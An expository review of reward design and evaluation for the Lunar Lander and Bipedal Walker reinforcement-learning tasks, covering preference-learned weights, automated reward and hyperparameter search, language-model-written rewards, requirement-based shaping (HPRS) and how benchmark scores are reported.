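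Both groups could already see where their reward disagreed with the expert, so the coefficient mainly saved them from counting the disagreements. It also didn't prevent basic mistakes. One participant in each group gave distance and speed positive weights, which reward the lander for moving away from the pad and for speeding up. Another participant, who didn't have the coefficient, made 79 adjustments and ended with +20 for crashing and +5 for every step on which a side engine fires. At γ = 0.99, firing a side engine forever is worth about 500 discounted points, compared with 100 for a safe landing.

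Two other participants chose almost the same weights: -1 for distance, +1 for leg contact, -10 for a crash and +10 for a safe landing. One set no penalty for fuel and got a success rate of 100% after only five adjustments. The other subtracted 0.1 points for each use of an engine and got 0%. The main engine fires up to about 100 times in an ordinary descent, so the penalty can cancel the whole reward for landing. The failed reward had the higher TAC, 0.68 against 0.62, perhaps because the expert also preferred efficient flights. A fuel penalty can help a reward rank finished flights and still discourage an untrained agent from flying.

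The study also limited participants to changing the weights of the eight features. They could not add a feature, such as the penalty for landing off the pad that Simmons and colleagues used, or change how the terms combine. Changing the weights in a sum cannot turn it into a product, such as the reward that *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes for a walker in another simulation suite. That reward multiplies a standing term by a speed term, so a fallen walker gets no reward however fast it slides.

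### Learning the weights from preferences

An algorithm could choose the weights instead, but TAC is hard to optimize directly. It only counts pairs, and a small change in one weight usually flips none of them, so the algorithm gets no hint about which way to move. Muslimani and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a smooth curve, which they call Soft-TAC:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

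$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two flights, $y$ is 1 if the expert prefers the first and -1 if the expert prefers the second, and α sets the steepness. When α is very large, each pair contributes close to 1 or -1, and the average equals TAC for data without ties. Training adjusts the weights to minimize 1 minus this average.

The usual alternative is cross-entropy, which turns the difference in returns into a probability that the expert prefers the first flight, and penalizes the reward for giving the expert's actual choices a low probability. Cross-entropy responds much more strongly than Soft-TAC to pairs that the learned reward ranks badly wrong. If the reward puts the wrong flight ahead by 5 points and α = 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy, which is nearly the maximum, but less than 0.0002 under Soft-TAC.

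Soft-TAC therefore ignores pairs that it gets badly wrong. This helps if the expert clicked on the wrong clip, but if the expert was right and the weights are wrong, it ignores the pairs that could correct the weights.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α and error-free labels, the best solutions are exactly the rewards that agree with every preference. The proof assumes that the candidates include such a reward. For the lander, the best learned reward reached a TAC of 0.88, which means it agreed with the expert on about 139 of the 148 pairs if there were no ties. Either no weighting of the eight features fits all of the expert's choices, or training didn't find one.

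They used all 148 pairs to learn ten rewards with each method, then trained agents on those rewards. The table compares the learned rewards with the default and three of the participants' rewards.

| Reward used in training | TAC | Success on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant's weights, fuel free | 0.62 | 100% |
| Similar weights with a fuel charge | 0.68 | 0% |
| +1,000 for a safe landing and nothing else | 0.73 | 17% |
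| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.80 to 0.85 | 50% |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% |

The difference between the two learning methods could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Soft-TAC did about as well as the participants who saw the coefficient, without their 44 rounds of adjustment, but it had about ten times as many preferences to work from.

The default reward agreed with the expert less often than any learned reward did, on only about 120 of the 148 pairs (assuming no ties), and still had a perfect success rate. But it gives much more for approaching the pad, relative to the reward for landing, than most of the learned rewards do. Some learned rewards also have odd details. The one with the highest TAC adds 0.18 points each time the main engine fires, so hovering earns points instead of losing them.

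TAC therefore measures whether a reward ranks a particular set of flights as the expert would. It doesn't measure whether an agent can learn from the reward, or what the agent will do in situations that those flights don't cover.

The perfect score also eases the earlier worry that a policy could pass the solved threshold while always missing the pad, since well-trained SAC agents evidently don't learn such policies.

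### Searching over weights and training settings together

A reward may fail because it is hard to learn from, so a designer can judge it by how well the trained agent performs. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) automates this. An outer loop proposes reward weights and training settings such as the learning rate and γ, and an inner loop trains a policy with them and measures its average landing time. The outer loop tries to reduce that time, but the agent trains only on the weighted reward.

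The outer loop uses an algorithm called DEHB. It creates new candidates by combining earlier ones, trains most of them briefly, and gives the promising ones three and then nine times as many steps. It trains each candidate with three seeds. A whole search uses as much computation as 133 full training runs for PPO or 80 for SAC. On the lander, the search could change the weights for distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, but not the final ±100 reward or the fuel penalties.

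Dierkes and colleagues ran each kind of search five times and retrained with the best settings from each run, using ten new seeds. The table gives the median landing times in steps.

| What the search could change | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard settings and reward) | 273 | 208 |
| Reward weights only | 287 | 175 |
| Training settings only | 265 | 194 |
| Both | 234 | 177 |

For PPO, searching over the reward weights and hyperparameters together gave the fastest landings, while searching over the weights alone did worse than leaving both unchanged. For SAC, searching over the weights alone was enough. Dierkes and colleagues conclude that the joint search generally adds little on a task as well studied as the lander, where people have already tuned the standard settings. They found larger gains on a simulated humanoid.

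The results also vary a lot between runs. The best single PPO result, 207 steps, came from searching for new reward weights while keeping the standard training settings, but the median result for that kind of search was poor. Adding a penalty for inconsistent landing times to the joint PPO search reduced the relative spread from 25% to 15% and slightly lowered the median time, to 227 steps.

To see why reward weights and training settings interact, Dierkes and colleagues trained PPO on grids that paired one reward weight with one training setting, with 100 values of each. The best distance weight depended strongly on the training settings, while the best tilt weight was mostly near zero regardless of them.

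The missing discount factor in the lander's shaping probably explains part of this. It leaves an extra penalty on every step far from the pad, which grows with both the distance weight and 1 - γ. With the default weight, the penalty starts at 1.4 points for γ = 0.99 and 0.14 for γ = 0.999, the study's standard values for SAC and PPO. A designer who tuned the distance weight with one algorithm and then switched to the other would change the penalty tenfold without editing the reward function. Someone who tested a new weight at only one value of γ could also reject a good weight, or see an improvement that disappears at another value.

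The winning weights are far smaller than the defaults. The best PPO reward weights distance at 3.1, speed at 1.0, tilt at 0.2 and leg contact at 4.5. The best SAC reward weights them at 5.9, 2.7, 1.1 and 5.5. With a distance weight of 3.1, a lander that comes to rest at x = 0.5 instead of the centre loses about 1.5 points, compared with 50 under the default.

Landing time doesn't depend on where the lander stops either, so little in this search favoured the pad. Still, the two best agents scored 286 and 288 when Dierkes and colleagues tested them with the default reward. With scores that high, few of their landings can have been far from the centre. The agents probably landed on the pad because it lies directly below the start and is the only place where the ground is always flat. On other terrain, the same weights might well produce a lander that stops wherever it can.

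### Keeping the parts of the reward separate

Designers can also put off choosing some of the weights. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, the four-action counterpart of its continuous multi-objective task, likewise reports the episode's outcome, the shaping reward and the two kinds of fuel use as four separate numbers. Both fuel entries lie between -1 and 0, which suggests that they record engine power before it is multiplied by the default weights of 0.3 and 0.03.

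This separates flights that get about the same score under the usual reward. Suppose one lander hovers for 300 steps and then lands at the centre of the pad, while another flies straight to level ground at x = 0.5. With an average opening push, both score about 230. Ignoring the side engines, the first gets about +100 for landing, +211 for shaping and -271 for the main engine, while the second gets about +100, +161 and -100. The first lander stopped in a better place but used much more fuel.

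Neither is better on every measure, so a designer has to decide how much fuel a pad landing is worth. The four numbers show this trade-off, but they don't show directly whether the lander is on the pad, because the shaping total still mixes distance with speed, tilt and leg contact. A lander resting at the centre with a tilt of 29 degrees would get the same 161 as the one at x = 0.5.

### Rewards written by language models

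Language models can write a reward as program code, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of features. In most methods, the model writes several candidate rewards from a description of the task, a learning algorithm trains a policy with each, and the model revises the most successful candidate. The training and revision then repeat.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods, distinguishes the reward from the fitness, which is the score by which the designer judges the trained policy. The aim is to find

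$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

where $A(R)$ is the policy that training produces with reward $R$, and $F$ is the fitness.

For Lunar Lander, the obvious choice of $F$ is the benchmark score, but this makes part of the comparison circular. Training on a new reward can produce a higher default score than training on the default reward, because the new one may be easier to learn from, but this doesn't show that it describes the task better. A search judged by the default score would prefer a reward whose policy always lands outside the flags and scores 230 to one whose policy lands on the pad 75% of the time and scores 225.

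*VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) avoided this on the lander by testing separately for a safe landing between the two yellow poles. Its system uses one language model to plan the reward and another to write the code, working from a description of the observations instead of the environment's source code. A third model can describe the trained agent's behaviour from a video, and the first two then revise the reward.

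They ran the lander experiment ten times with this video feedback and ten times without it, with 100 test landings after each training session. One round of feedback improved the success rate by 18.33% on average. They don't give the two success rates or compare the lander rewards with Klimov's default, so the experiment supports the feedback step but doesn't show whether the model's reward is better than his. They do compare the generated reward with the default for CartPole, a simpler balancing task, where it raised the success rate from 59% to 85%.

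Twenty-five people also watched videos from four tasks and rated whether the agent had followed its instructions. The average rating with visual instructions was 2.14 out of 5, lower than with text alone. The best lander videos scored above 4.9 when the instructions included text and 3.83 when they were only an annotated image. A user who can generate many rewards and watch the results may therefore find one that works much better than the average.

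The default score is a fairer measure when the reward stays fixed. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), language models write the lander's policy as code, and the search ranks the programs by their average default reward over ten episodes. This isn't circular, because every program is scored the same way. But the paper counts any episode with at least 200 points as a success, so a program could succeed without touching the pad.

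A separate test is harder to find for walking tasks, because they often have no clear moment of success. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares generated rewards for two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with the default Gymnasium reward. It labels the default "no shaping", although such rewards give credit for progress on every step, much as Bipedal Walker's does.

Muslimani and colleagues also used Hopper. They used Soft-TAC to learn rewards from people's ratings, then judged the resulting agents by their return under the default reward. These agents averaged 1,011, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the default reward. The second group had an advantage because it trained on the quantity being measured, so the gap doesn't show how well the learned rewards captured what the raters wanted.

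Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, let the language model write the fitness function as well. The model proposes a measure of success and turns it into code, and three such evaluators vote on the candidates. For the final comparison with the default rewards, however, Cardenoso and Caarls used measures they chose themselves, such as average forward speed for a four-legged runner.

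On average over ten runs, the generated rewards did worse than the default on all five of their tasks. The best of the ten did better than the default on some tasks, including the runner. They picked that reward using their own measures, so a user without such a measure would need another way to choose which run to keep.

Human judgment of videos is also an incomplete answer. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated policies for several simulated robots. On the humanoid tasks in HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the default reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

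The raters' judgments also had limits. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Forward speed is hard to judge by eye when the gait is poor, and contact force may not be visible at all. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's arm pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

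### Where the standard of success comes from

The outside standard a designer needs depends on the method used to rewrite the reward. TAC and Soft-TAC need someone to compare flights, and the clips have to include the mistakes that matter. If no clip shows a lander resting outside the flags, the designer can't use the preferences to make the reward discourage it.

An automated search needs a metric it can calculate for every trained policy, so a mistake in that metric affects every candidate. Landing time is easy to measure, but it needs a rule for crashes, since a lander that falls straight down reaches the ground first. Dierkes and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when the default reward is the metric. In a task where a robot arm wipes a table, searching over the reward weights raised the median task score from 101 to 108, but the default return fell from 108 to 77. The default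 reward rewarded the arm for staying in contact with the table, so an arm that left some dirt and kept touching the surface could score higher than one that finished quickly.

The multi-objective lander requires someone to choose between the trade-offs after training. When a language model writes the rewards, someone has to supply a success test or check the judge that replaces the test.

Even a success test for the lander takes care to write. Muslimani and colleagues require only one leg on the pad, while Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues require a safe landing between the poles. A craft that straddles the edge of the pad could pass the first test and fail the second, so success rates from the two studies aren't comparable. Neither test limits fuel use or time. A designer who cares about those has to add them as requirements, and can then try to build the reward from the requirements.

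## Rewards built from formal requirements

A designer can also write the requirements first and use a fixed procedure to turn them into a reward. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) describes one such procedure, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, and tests it on the lander and both walker courses. The designer chooses thresholds, such as the largest comfortable tilt, but doesn't have to set any weights.

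### Requirements that a program can check

Each requirement combines a condition on the state with one of four operators. The operator decides when an episode meets the requirement.

| Operator | An episode meets the requirement if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| ensure | the condition holds on every step | Safety |
| achieve | the condition holds at least once | Target |
| conquer | the condition holds from some step until the end | Target |
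| encourage | (always), but the condition should hold as often as possible | Comfort |

Safety ranks above the target, and the target ranks above comfort. Each task has exactly one target, and requirements within the same class rank equally. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) explain that an "encourage" requirement always counts as met because comfort is secondary and an agent that reaches the target safely has done its task.

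For the lander, Berducci and colleagues added an obstacle above the pad and wrote five requirements. Two *ensure* that the lander avoids the obstacle and stays within a horizontal limit, one requires it to *conquer* the landing area, and two *encourage* a small tilt and slow rotation.

The walker's one safety requirement is to keep its hull from touching the ground or any obstacle. Its target is to *achieve* the goal position, so reaching it once is enough. Its four comfort requirements are a level hull, slow rotation, little vertical movement and a minimum forward speed.

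### From requirements to a potential

In every state, each requirement gets a score from 0 to 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Target and comfort requirements can earn partial credit, with the score falling from 1 to 0 as the violation grows to its maximum.

The potential adds up these scores, after multiplying each one by the scores of all the requirements that outrank it:

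$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi} \Big( r(\varphi, s) \prod_{\varphi' \text{ outranks } \varphi} r(\varphi', s) \Big)$$

Here $r(\varphi, s)$ is the score of requirement $\varphi$ in state $s$. For the lander, with safety scores $a$ and $b$, target score $t$ and comfort scores $c_1$ and $c_2$, this becomes

$$\Psi = a + b + ab\,t + ab\,t\,(c_1 + c_2)$$

The highest possible value is 5.

The thresholds in this worked example come from the preprint of this work, which Aguilar, Berducci and colleagues first released in 2021 as *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards* and revised in 2022. The landing area runs from x = -0.15 to x = 0.15, and the obstacle covers x = 0 to x = 0.2 at a height of about 0.5. Suppose the lander is at x = 0.45 and height 0.4, 0.5 units from the nearest edge of the landing area. It is tilted by 11 degrees and rotating at twice the comfortable rate. Suppose also that the largest possible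 distance is 2 units and the largest angular velocity is 1.5.

| Requirement | State of the lander | Score | Multiplied by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the obstacle | Clear of it | 1 | – | 1 |
| Stay within x = ±1 | x = 0.45 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Reach the landing area | 0.5 units away | 0.75 | 1 × 1 | 0.75 |
| Tilt at most 60 degrees | 11 degrees | 1 | 1 × 1 × 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Angular velocity at most 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 × 1 × 0.75 | 0.375 |
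| Total | | | | 3.875 |

If the lander slows its rotation to the allowed limit, its potential rises by 0.375. The same correction on the pad would add 0.5, because comfort has more weight closer to the target. If the lander hits the obstacle instead, every term that depends on avoiding it drops to zero, and the potential falls from 3.875 to 1. In a plain sum of the five scores, the collision would subtract only 1 point.

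The reward on each step is

$$R + \Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$$

where the base reward $R$ is 1 if the new state satisfies the target condition and 0 otherwise. A lander can therefore collect 1 point on every step that it stays on the pad. The walker receives the base reward only once, because reaching the goal ends its episode.

### What the shaping adds to the objective

Berducci and colleagues prove that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, following the theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. The proof assumes a discount factor of γ = 1, but the lander and walker agents trained with γ = 0.99. The formula also keeps the last difference in potential, as the lander's default reward does.

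These details change what the agent learns to do. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$-\Psi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1}\,\Psi(s_t) + \gamma^{T-1}\,\Psi(s_T)$$

Because the weights on the potentials after the start sum to 1, the shaping rewards add up to a weighted average of those potentials minus the starting potential. The agent therefore gets more reward by keeping its potential high throughout the episode.

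In practice, the comfort requirements can change which policy is best. They couldn't if the theorem applied, because the base reward depends only on the target. For the walker, the potential reaches 6 and the base reward is a single point, so comfort has a lot of influence. A lander that stays on the pad can collect almost 100 discounted points of base reward, which is far more than its potential.

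Safety doesn't strictly outrank the target during training either, because the agent will accept a considerable risk of falling if the expected progress is large enough. Suppose a walker meets all the comfort requirements and moves at a pace that would take it to the goal in 500 steps. Its potential rises by about 0.01 per step, so walking on yields about 1 discounted point. A fall reduces its potential to zero, which loses about 1 point near the start and 3.5 points halfway to the goal. If we ignore the comfort it loses by standing still, trying to cross an obstacle has a higher expected return than standing still when the success rate is above 50% near the start or 78% at the halfway point.

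Berducci and Grosu take safety out of the reward and set a limit on violations instead. Each violation counts as 1, and the learner must keep the expected discounted total below a threshold chosen by the user. They describe this total as the probability of failure discounted over time, but the discounting makes late failures count for little. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts as only 0.049, so a walker that fell at that point in every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.05.

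### A common yardstick

The returns from different rewards aren't comparable. A successful walk earns more than 300 points under the default reward but only a few points under HPRS. Judging all the agents by the default reward would also favour those that had trained on it. Berducci and colleagues therefore assess each episode separately with

$$F = \text{safety} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{target} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{comfort}$$

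Safety is 1 if the episode meets every safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and the target is scored the same way. Comfort is the share of time steps on which the comfort conditions hold, averaged over those conditions. The target and comfort together can add at most 0.75 to the total score, so no unsafe episode can score higher than a safe one. Comfort also cannot make up for missing the target.

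The table compares this score with the default one for some simple walker episodes.

| Episode (calculated) | Assessment score | Default score before motor charges |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable walk, then a fall just before the end | about 0.25 | about 264 |
| Stands upright until time runs out | 1.19 | 0 |
| Reaches the end without any comfort | 1.5 | 364 |
| Reaches the end in full comfort | 1.75 | 364 |

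The two scores rank the first two episodes in opposite orders, because only the assessment score puts safety ahead of progress.

Averages of $F$ can still be ambiguous. An average of 1 could result from every episode being safe but none reaching the target, or from two thirds succeeding without comfort and the rest failing completely. Berducci and colleagues therefore also report separate success rates.

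### The rival rewards

They compared HPRS with the default reward and three other ways of turning requirements into a reward.

- **TLTL** joins all the requirements into one temporal-logic formula, which describes what must hold always or eventually. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a single number, called robustness, for how strongly the episode satisfied or violated the formula.
- **BHNR** calculates robustness over a sliding window of states, so the agent gets feedback during the episode. It also replaces the usual minimum and maximum operations with a kind of filter, so that one requirement is less likely to hide the others.
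- **Weighted sums** score each requirement separately and add the results with fixed weights. One version gives every requirement a weight of 1, and the other uses 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort.

### Safe agents that never arrive

Berducci and colleagues trained all the lander and walker agents with SAC, for 1.5 million steps on the lander, 2 million on the normal walker and 3 million on the hardcore walker. They used ten seeds per reward and tested each agent in 50 episodes. *HPRS* gives the following percentages of episodes that were safe, and that were both safe and on target.

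| Reward | Lander: safe | Lander: safe and on target | Walker: safe | Walker: safe and on target | Hardcore: safe | Hardcore: safe and on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 98 | 72 | 99 | 99 | 84 | 29 |
| TLTL | 92 | 0 | 96 | 45 | 98 | 0 |
| BHNR | 51 | 49 | 21 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, equal | 91 | 91 | 40 | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, decreasing | 94 | 91 | 43 | 43 | 6 | 3 |
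| HPRS | 91 | 91 | 96 | 96 | 85 | 85 |

TLTL agents had the best safety record on the hardcore course but never reached the goal. TLTL scores an agent only on the requirement it meets least well, so a walker far from the goal may get the same score whether or not it moves more comfortably. The score also comes only at the end of the episode, so the agent can't easily tell which actions helped.

On the hardcore course, agents trained with the default reward stayed safe in 84% of episodes, and agents trained with HPRS in 85%. But 55% of the default agents' episodes ended safely but short of the goal, presumably because the walker had stopped or run out of time, which fits the incentive to freeze in front of obstacles. With HPRS, every safe episode also reached the goal.

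HPRS may have helped by reducing the reward lost in early falls. Near the start of the course, attempting an obstacle increases the expected return if the chance of success is above about 50%, compared with 74% under the default reward at an ordinary walking pace. Further along, the threshold is no lower under HPRS than under the default, so this can only be part of the explanation.

Weighted sums did as well as HPRS on the lander, so multiplying the scores brought no visible benefit there. On the walker, weighted sums did much worse than HPRS. Berducci and colleagues attribute this to the choice of weights, but their two sets of weights gave nearly identical results on both courses. Their choice of weights mattered more on a simulated four-legged robot, which succeeded in 73% of episodes with equal weights and 7% with decreasing weights.

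The results for the lander and the walker are the same as in the 2022 version of the preprint. The 2025 article adds a cart-pole task with an obstacle, the four-legged robot and a humanoid, which make the overall results less favourable to HPRS. On the humanoid, HPRS reached the target safely in 74% of episodes, compared with 99% for the hand-written reward. Across all eight tasks, it did better than the hand-written reward on four and worse on four. The group's own description of the released agents, on the Ecosyste.ms page for the experiment code, *reward_shaping*, calls the two kinds "comparable".

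The article's claim that HPRS comes within 5% of the best reward on every task relies on a third measure, which weights successful episodes by comfort. This measure is 48% for HPRS on the normal walker. But the comfort scores reported elsewhere in the article average 93%, and weighting a 96% success rate by that average would give about 89%. The two sets of figures must come from different calculations or different agents, so the unweighted success rates are easier to interpret.

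### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Berducci and colleagues wrote both the requirements and the metric, $F$, used to score the agents. They didn't train any agent on $F$, but HPRS is built from the same requirements, while the default rewards are not. For the lander, the requirements make landing on the pad mandatory and the default reward does not, so the gap between 72% and 91% partly reflects a difference in what the two rewards require.

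The agents trained on the default reward avoided the added obstacle more reliably than those trained with HPRS, and 98% of their episodes were safe, so failing to notice it can't explain why they reached the pad less often. The default formula has no term for the obstacle, which could also have made the comparison unfair, but Aguilar and colleagues added its coordinates and a collision flag to the observations and ended the episode on a collision. They do not state whether a collision triggered the usual -100.

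They must have landed elsewhere or run out of time. In the user study by Muslimani and colleagues, agents trained with the default reward landed on the pad 100% of the time, but that task had no obstacle and required only one leg on the pad. In this experiment, the landing area was also narrower than the space between the flags, and the time limit was 600 steps instead of 1,000. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

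The lander's requirements also have a gap, because the two safety formulas cover the obstacle and the horizontal limit but not a crash into the ground, and none of the five formulas limits the landing speed. Since a crash ends the episode, a lander that crashed onto the pad would be there on the last step, and the formulas, read literally, could count it as safe and on target. The code may treat such a crash as a collision, but a reader can't tell this from the specification.

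For the hardcore walker, reaching the end is best under both the default reward and the requirements. The large gap there is therefore better evidence that HPRS is easier to learn from, at least with 3 million training steps. It doesn't show that the default reward favours the wrong final behaviour. Ha trained walkers with the standard body and reward for far longer, and they finished about 96% of hardcore courses, by the rough estimate given earlier.

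Tuning probably didn't favour HPRS, since Berducci and colleagues chose the SAC settings using the original environments and rewards. But they had to re-implement the rival rewards, and they acknowledge that this limits how faithful their versions are. The weak results for TLTL and BHNR may therefore reflect these implementations as well as the methods.

The walker's time limit was 500 steps on both courses, instead of 1,600 and 2,000. To cover the standard 84 units in that time, the robot would have to average 8.4 units, or four body lengths, per second. Since the default agents succeeded in 99% of their episodes on the normal course, the goal was probably much closer than the standard finish. A shorter course has fewer obstacles, so the 85% for HPRS isn't comparable with completion rates on the full hardcore course.

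### What comfort requirements change

Berducci and colleagues also trained HPRS agents without the comfort requirements. The table shows the percentage of time steps on which the agents met each condition.

| Condition | With comfort requirements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Lander: tilt | 99 | 99 |
| Lander: angular velocity | 97 | 98 |
| Walker: hull angle | 80 | 33 |
| Walker: vertical movement | 98 | 91 |
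| Walker: forward speed | 95 | 92 |
| Hardcore: hull angle | 70 | 29 |
| Hardcore: vertical movement | 83 | 75 |
| Hardcore: forward speed | 94 | 81 |

The walker's angular velocity stayed within its limit on at least 99% of steps either way. The hull angle changed most. Its limit is 5 degrees, and the default reward deducts less than half a point for a tilt that large, so a designer who wants a level hull gains a lot by stating it as a requirement. The lander's comfort limit is 60 degrees, which a controlled landing would rarely exceed, and adding that requirement made no difference.

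Comfort requirements can also conflict, because they have equal rank. In a driving task with both a minimum and a maximum speed, adding the comfort requirements raised compliance with the maximum from 36% to 99%, but compliance with the minimum fell from 89% to 48%. The Bipedal Walker results cover only comfort, so they don't show whether a more level walker fell more or less often.

### When the requirements describe the wrong task

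A formal specification can be precise and still fail to capture what the designer wants. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) give an example with the walker in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. They build reward monitors, small state machines that follow an episode step by step and reward the agent according to how well it has satisfied a logical formula so far. The monitors don't wait until the end of the episode, as TLTL does, or use a fixed window, as BHNR does.

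A Boolean monitor treats each property as true or false, while the quantitative monitor gives each property a value from 0 to 1. "Always upright" takes the lowest value that "upright" has had so far, and "eventually upright" takes the highest. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor withholds all further rewards and can impose a fixed penalty instead.

The walker's specification has two parts, "always upright" and "always smooth", each with a weight of 10. This seems to describe a robot that stands still, but "smooth" turns out to refer to forward speed:

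$$\text{upright} = 1 - \frac{|\theta|}{0.4} \qquad \text{smooth} = 1 - \frac{|v - 0.12|}{0.1}$$

Neither value can fall below 0. The variable $v$ is the horizontal velocity as the agent observes it, and 0.12 corresponds to about 1 simulator unit per second. To measure task completion, Adalat and Belardinelli average the two values on the last step of the episode.

| Walker with a level hull (calculated) | Upright | Smooth | Task completion | Default score before motor charges |
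|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,600 steps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Walks at 1 unit per second for 1,600 steps | 1 | 1 | 100% | about 139 |
| Walks steadily and finishes in time | 1 | 0 | 50% | 364 |

A motionless walker therefore gets 50%. A walker that finishes the course at a steady pace also gets 50%, because it has to average at least 2.6 units per second and "smooth" is 0 above about 1.8 units per second. A walker that gets 100% covers only 32 of the 84 units before time runs out.

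Over ten runs of 500,000 steps with PPO, the agents averaged 16.78% with the default reward, 14.43% with the quantitative monitor and 7.43% with the Boolean one. An agent that only stood upright would have scored about 50%. The averages cover all the training episodes, including early ones that probably ended in falls, so they don't describe the finished agents.

The word "always" causes another problem. The walker starts almost at rest, where "smooth" is 0, and the lowest value so far can never rise. Read literally, the specification fails on the first step, and the rule for safety formulas then blocks every later reward. However, the quantitative monitor produced higher scores than the Boolean one, so the code may work differently from the published formula.

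Adalat and Belardinelli left out distance because they restricted the specifications to what the agent can observe, and the 24 numbers the walker observes don't include its position. They note that a monitor could use other information from the simulator, as the default reward does. They also suggest checking whether the legs touch the ground alternately, which would turn one of the unstated wishes about gait into a requirement.

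Their lander specification has a similar gap. It calculates the reward for a "soft landing" from closeness to the pad, tilt and angular velocity, but not from the speed of descent. A lander that hit the centre of the pad at high speed, upright and without rotating, would get almost full marks for softness. A designer could catch this before training by calculating the score of one deliberate crash. Scoring one walker that finishes the course would likewise have revealed that "smooth" penalizes the walker for being too fast.

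## What score comparisons say about algorithms

Many researchers keep the default reward and use the two tasks to compare learning algorithms. The scores show which algorithms can learn the tasks. Their ranking is less certain, because it also depends on how long each one trained, who chose the settings and how the researchers averaged the results.

### Current scores

SLM Lab is an open-source library of reinforcement-learning algorithms whose maintainers publish their own test results. In January 2026 they retrained three algorithms on the continuous lander, with four seeds and 300,000 steps each. *SLM-Lab Benchmarks* lists scores of 208.60 for SAC, 165.48 for PPO and -38.18 for A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. The table compares these scores with the library's older results, which its *Discrete Environment Benchmark* dates to September 2019, and with those of *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library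 for testing agents against deliberate disturbances. The *RoAd-RL* scores come from training without disturbances.

| Results | Lander | A2C | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM Lab, 2019 | Version 2, four actions | 25 and 68 (two variants) | 192 | 214 | 276 |
| SLM Lab, January 2026 | Version 3, continuous | -38 | – | 165 | 209 |
| RoAd-RL, 2026 | Version 2, continuous for SAC only | – | 273 | 122.5 | 286 |

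SAC ranks first in every row, but the order of DQN and PPO varies. PPO scored 22 points higher than DQN in SLM Lab's 2019 runs and 151 points lower in *RoAd-RL*, although both sets of runs used the same version of the lander with the same four actions.

SLM Lab's tests don't include Bipedal Walker, so the widest comparison for it is still the Hugging Face leaderboard, with entries from 2024 or earlier. The agents that come with Stable Baselines3 average 334.73 with TQC, 318.83 with TD3, 300.85 with A2C, 300.53 with SAC, 288.30 with PPO and 153.32 with DDPG.

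The solved threshold of 300 no longer separates the better algorithms from the worse ones. Of the 86 walker entries, 26 average at least 300, and they include agents trained with TQC, SAC, TD3, PPO, A2C and augmented random search. The PPO agent from Stable Baselines3 misses the threshold, but eleven other PPO entries pass it. Average scores for PPO entries range from -96 to 320.69, so a score of 288 mostly reflects how that particular agent was trained.

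Algorithms that all pass eventually may still differ in how fast they learn. SLM Lab's lander table is largely a test of speed because it limits training to 300,000 steps. PPO needs many steps because it discards its experience after each update, while SAC and DQN store and reuse theirs. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026) gives PPO a million steps on the lander and DQN half a million, so PPO's 165 in SLM Lab's table comes from less than a third of the training it gets in that paper. SLM Lab's *Changelog* marks PPO as having passed the Box2D tasks, perhaps because of its result on the four-action lander or a later run.

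Step counts also leave out how long each step takes to process. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) introduces an algorithm, AA-PDA, that trains 20 to 27 times faster than TD3 in running time. TD3 scores substantially higher on Bipedal Walker, so the better choice could depend on whether running time or the number of simulated steps is limited.

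### Which score a paper reports

*RoAd-RL* reports its results as the highest reward an agent reached. SLM Lab's *Discrete Benchmark* uses a much stricter rule. It averages the last 100 checkpoints in each run, then averages those results over four seeds. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, that covers the last 100,000 steps, or a third of the lander's training. An agent that improved steadily from 150 to 270 during those steps would score about 210. SAC's scores of 209 and 286 could therefore come from agents that ended up about equally good.

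Picking the checkpoint with the highest training score also selects partly for luck. Training scores fluctuate, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually above that checkpoint's true average. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint first and then testing it on new episodes.

The same problem affects the choice of seed. A leaderboard entry is usually one trained agent, and its owner can train ten and upload the best. Its score is useful to someone who needs a working walker, but it doesn't show how the next training run would turn out.

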